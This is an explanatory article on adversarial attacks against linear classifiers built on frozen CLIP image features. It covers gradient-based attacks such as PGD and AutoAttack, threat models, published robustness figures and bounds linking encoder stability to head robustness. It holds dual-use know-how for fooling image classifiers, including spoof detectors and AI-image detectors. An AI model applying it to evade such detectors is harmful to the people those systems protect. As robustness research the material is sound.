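# Adversarial attacks on linear classifiers built on frozen CLIP features

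## What a linear head on frozen CLIP features is, and what counts as an attack

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. The image network, called the encoder, turns a picture into a feature vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Pictures of similar things tend to get similar vectors, which makes the encoder a convenient base for image classifiers. Someone who wants to sort pictures into categories can download the encoder and train only a linear head, one small layer that turns the feature vector into a score for each category. Because the encoder's weights stay fixed, its outputs are called frozen features.

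As with other neural networks, a deliberate change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make these classifiers give a wrong answer. Anyone, including an attacker, can also download the encoder, which does nearly all of the computation.

### How CLIP's encoder learns

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images collected from the internet with their accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives short pseudocode for the training procedure. Each step takes a batch of N image–text pairs. The image encoder turns the images into vectors, the text encoder does the same for the texts, and a learned matrix for each encoder projects its vectors into a shared space. The procedure then scales each projected vector to length one, so the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between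 them.

The result is an N×N table of cosines. The N entries on the diagonal belong to the true pairs and all the others to mismatched ones. Training treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these N texts came with this image?) and each column as the same question in reverse. Write $u_i$ for the unit-length vector of image i, $v_i$ for that of its text, and τ for a learned scale factor (the inverse of what the literature calls the temperature). The loss is then

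$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

Increasing the numerators pulls matched pairs together, and decreasing the denominators pushes mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI used N = 32,768, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. The largest vision transformer (ViT, the network type behind most CLIP encoders in use) took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, which partly explains why so few downstream users repeat the training.

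### The head, trained or written in words

The whole classifier fits in one formula:

$$f(x) = W g(x)$$

Here x is the image, g(x) is the encoder's feature vector with d entries, and W is a matrix with one row of d weights per class. The score for class k is the dot product of row $w_k$ with g(x), and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Many heads also add a constant to each score, which can be included in W by appending a 1 to g(x). With only two classes, a single row is enough, and the sign of the score determines the prediction.

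There are two usual ways to adapt such a classifier to a task with labelled images. Linear probing trains W and leaves g unchanged, while full fine-tuning trains both. The CLIP paper uses linear probing for its broad comparison of encoders, partly because full fine-tuning can repair defects in the pre-trained features and so hide them, while a linear classifier is too inflexible to do this. That argument is about fair measurement, but the limitation also matters for security, because fitting W cannot reduce any sensitivity g has to small changes in an image.

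CLIP also offers a head that needs no labelled images. Write a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, run the sentences through the text encoder, and compare the image with each. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the score of class k as

$$f_k(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t_k)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\psi(t_k)\|_2}$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and $t_k$ the sentence for class k. Set g(x) to the normalised image vector, stack the normalised text vectors as the rows of W, and this is f(x) = W g(x) again. It is known as the zero-shot head, since it has seen no examples from the task. The text encoder runs once per class, and after that W is a fixed table of numbers like any other.

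The decision remains that of a linear classifier after dividing by $\|\phi(x)\|_2$, because the division scales every class's score for a given image by the same positive number and so preserves their ranking. In the CLIP paper, the heads trained on CLIP's vision transformers took their features from before the final projection and normalisation, whereas the zero-shot head works after both. "Frozen CLIP features" can therefore mean two different vectors from the same network, and a robustness figure for one head is only indirect evidence about the other.

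The trained and zero-shot heads also differ in accuracy on unattacked images. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, training a head raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%. The zero-shot head did poorly on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images and detecting tumours. With very few labels, however, the zero-shot head can be more accurate. Averaged over the paper's datasets, a trained head needed about four labelled images per class to match it.

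### Why people freeze the encoder

The plainest reason to freeze the encoder g is to save computation. Its output for a given training image never changes, so a practitioner can compute each feature vector once, store it, and fit the head on the stored vectors, at least when the images are not augmented. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on Meta's family of encoders trained on images without captions, notes that one pass through a frozen encoder can also serve several tasks, which matters most on small devices.

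The other reason is that labeled data can be scarce. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) tests linear heads on 24 frozen encoders, including CLIP's, for detecting whether a face-recognition camera is looking at a live person or at a printed photo or replayed video. Public datasets for this task are tiny compared with those used for modern pre-training. The largest head had about 3,000 trainable weights, on top of an encoder with 5.5 billion frozen ones, and it had the lowest average error of any model tested (1.6%) when the training and test images came from the same dataset. It did much worse across datasets. When trained on one collection, it had an error of 4.4% on that collection and between 14.7% and 45.3% on the other three. These errors were measured on unmodified recordings, and the "attacks" in the paper's title are the photos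 and replays, not the pixel-level attacks discussed below. Someone trying to get past face recognition would still have a reason to use pixel-level attacks against such a detector.

Siméoni and colleagues list histopathology, medical imaging and remote sensing among the fields that already benefit from encoders like DINOv2, the predecessor of their own encoder. CLIP's frozen image encoder is also part of vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use a language model in place of the linear head.

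### Adversarial examples and their budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a deep network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible pattern, which they found by maximising the network's error. The same pattern often fooled a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as ordinary examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Adversarial examples differ from noisy or blurred images because a person or an optimiser has intentionally searched for the change that does the most harm.

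Making "small" precise takes a budget, written ε. In the most common version the attacker may change every pixel value, each by at most ε. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and x + δ must still be a valid image. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, hence the odd-looking fractions: a budget of 1/255 lets each value move by one step, 4/255 by four and 8/255 by eight. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do. It is targeted if the attacker wants one class in particular, which is a stricter demand (except with two classes, where the only wrong answer is also the only target).

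Perturbation sizes are conventions that differ between communities. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32×32-pixel pictures, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Work on CLIP mostly uses smaller ones. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains and evaluates at 1/255 and 2/255, and Schlarmann and colleagues test at 2/255 and 4/255.

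A budget of 1/255 per colour value can add up to a substantial change, because the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a standard CLIP input (224×224 pixels with three colour values each). If every value changes by the full 1/255, the Euclidean (straight-line) length of the change is $\sqrt{150528}/255$, or about 1.5. For a budget of 8/255 on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, the length is about 1.7. By this measure, the smallest budget in the CLIP literature is nearly as large as the largest one on CIFAR-10.

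*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch them almost every time, and that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution grows. This is a fair objection to rankings at a budget of 8/255, but it does less to defend CLIP's robustness, because Schlarmann and colleagues found that the original encoder with a zero-shot head was already completely non-robust at 2/255.

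### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right before any attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when the attacker can make any change within the budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks trained specifically for robustness and reports robust accuracies of 26–64% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, with clean accuracies of 50–84%. The robust models that had a directly matched ordinary counterpart scored 8.5 to 20 points below it on clean images. A defended CLIP classifier should therefore be judged against robust accuracies well below 100%, and some loss of clean accuracy is normal.

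The catch in the definition is the word *any*. Checking every permitted change is computationally intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer neural networks. What researchers do instead is run an attack and count the survivors. If the attack succeeds on an image, the matter is settled for that image. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a lopsided kind of evidence: a robust accuracy of zero is final, while a robust accuracy of 50% is only as good as the attack behind it. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, often far below what attacks suggest.)

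The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) helped to establish as the standard test. Starting from the image or a random point near it, PGD computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the classifier's loss, takes a small step that way, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\right)$$

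with η the step size and P the clipping.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss usually used for L. The problem with the loss applies directly to linear heads. Multiplying W by 1,000 changes no predictions, but the classifier's confidence can get so close to 100% that the gradient rounds to zero and PGD can't make progress. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with nearly the same problem. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

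AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

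AutoAttack suits a plain linear head on a frozen encoder well. This design has usable gradients, behaves deterministically and runs no optimisation loop at prediction time, as RobustBench requires of the classifiers it accepts. However, the targeted form of AutoAttack's scale-free loss divides by a gap that involves the third and fourth highest scores, so a two-class head such as a spoof detector needs a substitute for that loss.

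Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test. If a defence has unusual parts, the evaluator should also run an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes an attacker who can compute gradients through the entire classifier. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and NIST's examples include one who knows the feature representation but not the rest of the system.

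For a classifier f(x) = W g(x), a white-box attacker knows both the encoder g and the head W, a gray-box attacker knows only g, and a black-box attacker knows neither. The gray-box case is the natural one for a frozen public encoder, because anyone can download g while W stays on the owner's server. It is a bit artificial for a classifier that a company trains from scratch, since anyone who could steal most of the network could probably steal the last layer too.

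The attacker still has to know which encoder the classifier uses. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, argue that it is feasible to guess this accurately, because few organisations can afford to train such models, most users get them from the same one or two sites, and those sites publish download counts. In June 2023 a handful of models dominated the zero-shot classification list on Hugging Face, the main site, and nearly all of them were standard vision transformers from OpenAI or the open-source group LAION. An unsure attacker can also optimise one image against several candidate encoders at once. More encoders are available now, as the 24 in the study by Lorenz and colleagues show, but that is still few enough for an attacker to work through.

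The zero-shot head is even more exposed. Its W comes from class names and a text encoder that is as public as the image encoder, so an attacker who can guess the class names and prompt wording can rebuild the head and gain white-box access. A trained head keeps W private, but this helps only to the extent that attacks need W. Inkawhich and colleagues built attacks that don't need it, which push an image's features away from their original values.

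## How an attack on the head runs back through the encoder

A white-box attack uses backpropagation, the same procedure that trains neural networks, to change the image instead of the weights.

### From the loss to the pixels

The encoder maps an image x, say of a dog, to a vector z = φ(x), which is normalised to u = z/‖z‖. A zero-shot head then gives class k the score $s_k = \tau\, w_k \cdot u$, which now includes CLIP's scale factor τ. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log $p_y$, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class y a high probability.

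Training lowers L by changing weights. The attacker raises L by changing x, and so needs to know how L responds to each pixel value. The chain rule gives the answer one stage at a time, starting from the output. Through the softmax and W, the gradient with respect to the normalised features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \tau \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

The loss therefore rises fastest when the features move away from the text vector for "dog" and towards those of the other classes, in proportion to each class's current probability. With a trained two-class head that has a single weight vector, the direction of fastest increase lies along that vector for every image.

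The next stage is the normalisation:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(I - uu^{\top}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}$$

The bracket removes the part of the gradient along u, because the length of z doesn't affect the scores. The gradient calculation skips this stage if the head was trained on unnormalised features.

What remains is the encoder:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = J_\phi(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

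Here $J_\phi(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. Software works backwards through the transformer's layers without ever building this table, and ends with one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes with that value.

PGD then takes its signed step, clips the result and repeats the calculation on the changed image. Using only the gradient's sign suits a budget that limits each value separately, because moving an unimportant pixel less would not allow a larger change to any other pixel.

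None of these steps changes any weights. Freezing an encoder prevents training on the new task from updating its weights, but does not affect the derivative of its output with respect to the image. Wan and Yang (2026) define such an attacker in *VoteAlign*, one that computes gradients with respect to the input while the weights of a frozen CLIP classifier stay fixed. Freezing also saves the attacker some computation, because the backward pass can skip the weight gradients that training would need.

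The confusion may come from how people run frozen encoders. The owner usually switches off gradient tracking or trains the head on stored feature vectors, so their code can't compute gradients with respect to the pixels. An attacker can run another copy of the encoder with tracking switched on, so an attack that fails in a robustness test only because the owner's code lacks a gradient isn't evidence of robustness.

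### How tiny changes add up

To see how much a small budget can do, take the gap between the correct class y and one rival k:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - f_k(x) = (w_y - w_k)\cdot g(x)$$

The classifier prefers k to y once m is negative. For a small change δ, a first-order approximation gives

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is to spend the whole budget on every value, always against the sign of the gradient. Every term in the sum is then negative, and the gap shrinks by

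$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For an illustration with invented but convenient numbers, take CLIP's standard input of 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average absolute gradient of 0.01. Changing one value over its entire range would then move the gap by only about 0.01. With ε = 1/255, however, the attacker can shift the gap by

$$\frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9$$

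After the softmax, a shift of 5.9 divides the odds of the correct class against its rival by about 365. With only these two classes, 99% confidence in the correct class would drop to about 21%. The released CLIP models have τ of about 100, so the shift corresponds to a change of only 0.059 in the difference between two cosines.

Now give every pixel value a change of the same size but a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is

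$$\frac{0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 0.015$$

This is smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of the number of values, and the classifier stays 99% sure. The calculation assumes gradients of equal size; if they follow a bell curve, the factor is about 310. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for linear classifiers. In its example with 2,500 dimensions, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change to have a comparable effect.

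Real encoders show the same contrast between noise and attacks. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that Gaussian noise at 4/255 barely moved CLIP's features, although an attack at 1/255 can ruin its accuracy, as the figures below show. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, compared noise with attacks on seven detectors of AI-generated images, several of them built on CLIP. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image. At budgets from 8/255 to 32/255, noise reduced the average AUROC by 10–16% of its original value, and the attack reduced it by 65–87%. The attack did not use the target detector's gradients, so the comparison probably understates a white-box attack's advantage over noise.

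The sum also explains why an attack is stronger when the attacker can set more values independently. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a vision transformer (not CLIP) used to spot images from outside its training classes. Its 384×384-pixel inputs were enlarged from 32×32 pictures. An attack of 1/255 on the enlarged picture cut AUROC from 97.98% to 41.33%, while an attack of the same size before enlargement cut it only to 93.11%. Each value in the small picture controls a block of roughly 12×12 enlarged pixels, so gradients of opposite sign within a block cancel.

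### Why the attack takes many small steps

The approximation holds only close to the original image. The encoder is nonlinear, so its gradient changes as the image changes, and a pixel's gradient sign that was right at the start may be wrong partway through the perturbation. A different class may also become the closest rival. Some pixel values reach their minimum or maximum and can't be pushed further. The linear estimate also grows without limit as ε increases, even though a cosine can't exceed one.

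De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, point out that a single signed step is optimal only as the budget ε approaches zero. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CLAP*, attacked CLIP ViT-B/16 with a zero-shot head on four image datasets, using a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Average accuracy fell from 77.4% on clean images to 63.5% under Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole budget in one step. It fell to 13.0% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing only the one-step attack would have made CLIP seem fairly robust.

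Too large a step size can also weaken the attack. When Eddoubi and colleagues tuned their attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a step size of 0.01 reduced AUROC by 64.8% on average. A step size of 0.05, which exceeds the budget, reduced it by 40.1%.

### How far undefended CLIP falls

In January 2021, a week after OpenAI announced CLIP, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* described an attack on a zero-shot head that classified 87.37% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. For each image, Fort chose a wrong class and followed the gradient towards it. Fewer than 100 steps typically raised that class's probability above 90%, and the changes to the image were hard to see.

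The altered images also fooled heads built from differently worded class names. An airplane image that Fort had altered to be classified as "frog" was classified as "toad" when he changed the class names. The attack still worked with long descriptions such as "a four legged creature that barks", though much less often. This would be expected from the gradient, because text vectors for related phrases lie close together, so moving the features towards one brings them closer to the others.

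Two months later Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, added a handwritten label to each picture. Correct labels raised accuracy to 100% on the 10,000 test images, but small pixel changes could still easily flip the answer. When he allowed changes only within the label, attacks with the same budget often failed. He thought this might be due to the label's small area, which would fit with an attack's effect being a sum over pixels.

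His 2022 paper tested whether CLIP could work as an out-of-distribution detector, telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images by comparing each one with the class names of both datasets. A perturbation of 1/255 reduced AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack nearly reversed the ranking. The sample was small (128 perturbed images), but CLIP did worse than every other detector in the paper.

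Better measurements now come from papers that propose defences and report results for the original CLIP as a comparison. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes the usual test as ten steps of PGD at 1/255 or 4/255 on 16 datasets, by an attacker with full access to the weights and gradients. Nie and colleagues use this test at 1/255 and stronger attacks at 4/255. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, use the ten-step attack at 4/255, and *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) extends it to 100 steps on eight datasets. Researchers who propose defences have a reason to prefer a low baseline, but each successful attack still shows that the original model can be fooled on that input.

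All figures in this table are for zero-shot heads with no defence. "General" means the average over six datasets of everyday objects, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

| Encoder | Images | Attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | General | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 76.7% | 4.0% | Nie and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | General | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 83.7% | 4.0% | Nie and colleagues |
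| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 datasets | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 63.6% | 1.0% | Nie and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | General | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 79.4% | 0.0% | Nie and colleagues |
| CLIP | 16 datasets | PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 61.51% | 0.06% | Jiang and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8 datasets | PGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 61.4% | 0.0% | *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* |

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, attacks at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 85.08% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 59.72% to zero on ImageNet. The highest accuracy on any dataset was 0.60%. Replacing the cross-entropy with a loss based on the score gap made no real difference (0.07% on average).

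Even at 1/255, the little accuracy that remains is mostly uninformative. In tests of ViT-B/16 by Nie and colleagues, the highest robust accuracy was 7.4%, on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images where clean accuracy was 48.4%, no better than guessing. The next highest was 4.8%, on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes where clean accuracy was 97.5%. The tests used ten steps of PGD, which is not an especially strong attack, so the true figures may be lower.

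A larger encoder doesn't help much either. ViT-L/14 is 7 points better than ViT-B/32 on clean images from the general datasets but no better under attack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports figures for both encoders that match the earlier work's to the decimal and were apparently taken from it, so they don't count as a replication.

### Heads trained on labelled images

The gradient path is the same for a trained head, except that W differs and the normalisation is sometimes missing. White-box measurements are much scarcer for trained heads, though, and the clearest come from detectors of AI-generated images, which have only two classes.

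De Rosa and colleagues trained a single layer on frozen features from CLIP ViT-L and from the larger EVA-CLIP ViT-g. They attacked 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images with PGD and two related methods. Every attack succeeded on every image at both strengths tested. The root-mean-square change averaged roughly 4 colour levels out of 255 at the weaker setting and roughly 8 at the stronger one. The paper considers a known detector easy to fool.

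Eddoubi and colleagues retrained a similar detector, with a linear classifier on CLIP's 768 features. It was 95% accurate on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.95. Ten steps of PGD at 16/255 reduced the AUROC to 0.00, so practically every fake scored below every real image. The attack altered both real and fake images, which makes it harsher than an attack by a forger who can change only the fakes. The perturbation budget is also large, and the paper does not describe the changes as imperceptible.

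These results agree with the zero-shot ones, but they don't show how a trained head would do at 1/255, because the changes tested were several times larger.

Cai and colleagues attacked both the zero-shot head on CLIP ViT-B/16 and linear heads trained on one labelled image per class. This is a rare direct comparison on the same encoder and images. "CW" is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the score gap instead of the cross-entropy. The figures are averages over their four collections, at a budget of about 8/255.

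| Head on CLIP ViT-B/16 | One step (FGSM) | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.5% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Trained on one image per class | 42.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |

The trained head looks more robust under PGD but less robust under CW. Accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure for each head is the better estimate, and the trained head has the lower estimate. Its apparent advantage under PGD may come from the cross-entropy loss, which works poorly when a head's scores are badly scaled. One image per class also produces a weak classifier, so the attacks probably don't explain all of the difference.

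Both heads keep more accuracy at about 8/255 than CLIP keeps at 4/255 in the defence papers, and the difference in images seems unlikely to explain all of the gap. The attack was probably weaker than its nominal budget suggests, perhaps because of its step size or the scale on which the code measured ε. The comparison between the two heads is still useful, but the 11% and 7% figures are not reliable measures of CLIP's robustness at this budget.

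Even less has been published on newer encoders. *Dithering Defense* (2026) trains linear heads on DINOv2 but tests SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP's training method, only as the frozen front end of a vision-language model. Published results are hard to find for the obvious experiment, which is to train a many-class head on frozen CLIP or SigLIP features with plenty of labelled images, then run AutoAttack at 1/255 and 4/255 on both that head and the zero-shot head.

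## How the encoder's stability limits the head's robustness

An attacker who can change only the image can affect a linear head only by moving the feature vector it receives. If that vector barely moves, the scores can't change much either, whatever the head's task. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) made this precise with two theorems about classifiers of the form f(x) = W g(x). One gives a condition under which a prediction can't flip, and the other limits how much the average loss can rise. Both hold however the encoder was trained, and they apply to trained heads as well as to zero-shot heads if g(x) is the normalised feature vector.

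### When a prediction cannot flip

Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class y. Its score gap over a rival class j is again $m_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot g(x)$, and after the attacker adds δ to the image, the gap becomes

$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot g(x+\delta) = m_j + (w_y - w_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)$$

The attacker controls only the last term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the attack can reduce the gap by at most $\|w_y-w_j\|_2$ times the feature displacement, the distance between g(x+δ) and g(x). Class j can't overtake class y while that product is smaller than $m_j$. Requiring this of every rival gives the flip condition:

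$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 < \min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, which is the distance from g(x) to the nearest point where another class would tie.

For example, if two classes' scores differ by 1.0 and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the feature vector must move at least 0.5 before the scores tie. Between two unit vectors, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of about 29 degrees. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) derived the exact limit for unit vectors in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, which is 30 degrees here. It is about a degree larger because the nearest point where the scores tie lies off the unit sphere, and normalised features always lie on it.

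Zero-shot heads can have much smaller margins, even when their confidence is high. If a CLIP classifier is 99% sure of one class against a single rival, and CLIP's scale factor is 100, the image's cosines with the two text vectors differ by 0.046. If the cosine between the text vectors is 0.8 (an invented value), their difference has length 0.63, and the margin is about 0.073, or 4 degrees. The scale factor has no effect on the margin because it multiplies the gap between the cosines and the weights equally.

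### A bound on the rise in loss

The other theorem concerns averages. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the expected loss on clean images and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ for the expected loss when an attacker does the worst possible within the budget. For a sample of n images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \|W\|\, C\, S + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

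S, the adversarial sensitivity score, is the largest feature displacement the budget allows for each image, averaged over images. C limits how fast the loss can change as the classifier's scores change. For cross-entropy, C is 2 if ‖W‖ is the length of W's longest row. B is the largest value the loss can take.

In the proof, a displacement of length d changes the score of class k by at most $\|w_k\|_2\,d$, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, and the loss changes by at most C times the largest change in any score. The last term of the bound covers sampling error and is about 1.4% of B with 10,000 images and ρ = 5%. This term is valid only if the images played no part in training the head. It disappears if the bound is stated for one fixed set of images.

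For cross-entropy, the gradient formula from the previous section gives a tighter bound. The loss depends on the features only through the differences $w_k - w_y$, so the length of the largest such difference can replace twice the length of the longest row. In the two-class CLIP example, this cuts the multiplier on S from 200 to 63.

S involves neither labels nor W, so anyone with the encoder and some unlabelled pictures can estimate it before choosing a task.

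### Large displacements can be harmless

Both theorems show that a stable encoder guarantees a robust head if the margins are wide enough, but a head can also be robust when the encoder is unstable. For example, the differences between the weight vectors of a ten-class head on 768 unnormalised features span at most nine dimensions. The features could move any distance along the other 759 without changing the gap between any two scores. An attacker who knows W will therefore try to move the features within those nine dimensions.

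*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives some support for the converse. It analyses a simplified network on data in which each example combines a few hidden components, and proves that ordinary pre-training can reach a perfect optimum and still produce features on which a normally trained head is not robust. Adversarial pre-training avoids this in the same model.

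Experiments on real encoders are consistent with this. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares encoders built on ResNet, a convolutional network, and finds that vulnerability on ImageNet correlates strongly with vulnerability after linear probing on other datasets. Attacks reduced the performance of one encoder, MoCoV3, by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% after linear probing. These encoders are not CLIP, and a correlation across encoders doesn't guarantee how robust a particular head will be.

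### Tests on two robust encoders

Nern and colleagues tested the theorems with linear heads on two convolutional encoders from RobustBench. Other researchers had trained one encoder on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, both adversarially, meaning on images perturbed to cause errors. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). The attacks ran 20 steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

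In the table, "scaled loss rise" is the increase in cross-entropy under attack divided by ‖W‖C, which should never exceed the sensitivity score.

| Encoder's training data | Task | Sensitivity score | Scaled loss rise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the flip condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.09 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
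| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.08 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.11 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.33 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the flip condition survived the attack, and the score exceeded the scaled loss rise in all six cases. But the bounds are loose. The score was about 12 to 55 times the loss rise it limits, and in the four cases with scores below 3, between 18% and 66% of the surviving images met the condition.

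The shares are rough. When Nern and colleagues repeated the measurement for the CIFAR-100 encoder, they got 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%. In the same test, doubling the budget to 16/255 left robust accuracies of 18.4%, 28.5% and 31.4%. They take this as a sign that most images meeting the condition also resist the stronger attack. That is plausible, since those images lie furthest from a boundary relative to their displacement, but the totals don't show that the images meeting the condition are the ones that resist.

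Sensitivity scores are comparable only within one encoder, because multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every weight by ten makes the score ten times as high without changing the classifier. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, likewise note that a head can compensate for a change in the features' overall scale. This helps explain why the ImageNet encoder did so well on Intel Image despite a score of 2.75, while the CIFAR-100 encoder, with a score of 0.98, lost much of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other reason is that the attack budget was eight times smaller on Intel Image.

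In a smaller experiment that included encoders without adversarial training, Nern and colleagues trained a small network to read the orientation of simple shapes, then fitted new linear heads to predict size, orientation and position. At 16/255, the encoder's sensitivity score was 23.8 after ordinary training and 2.29 after adversarial training. An untrained network with random weights scored 29.25, so ordinary training had made the encoder only slightly more stable by this measure. The scaled loss rise was between 1.20 and 3.32 for the ordinary encoder and at most 0.10 for the adversarially trained one.

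### Small weights and wide margins

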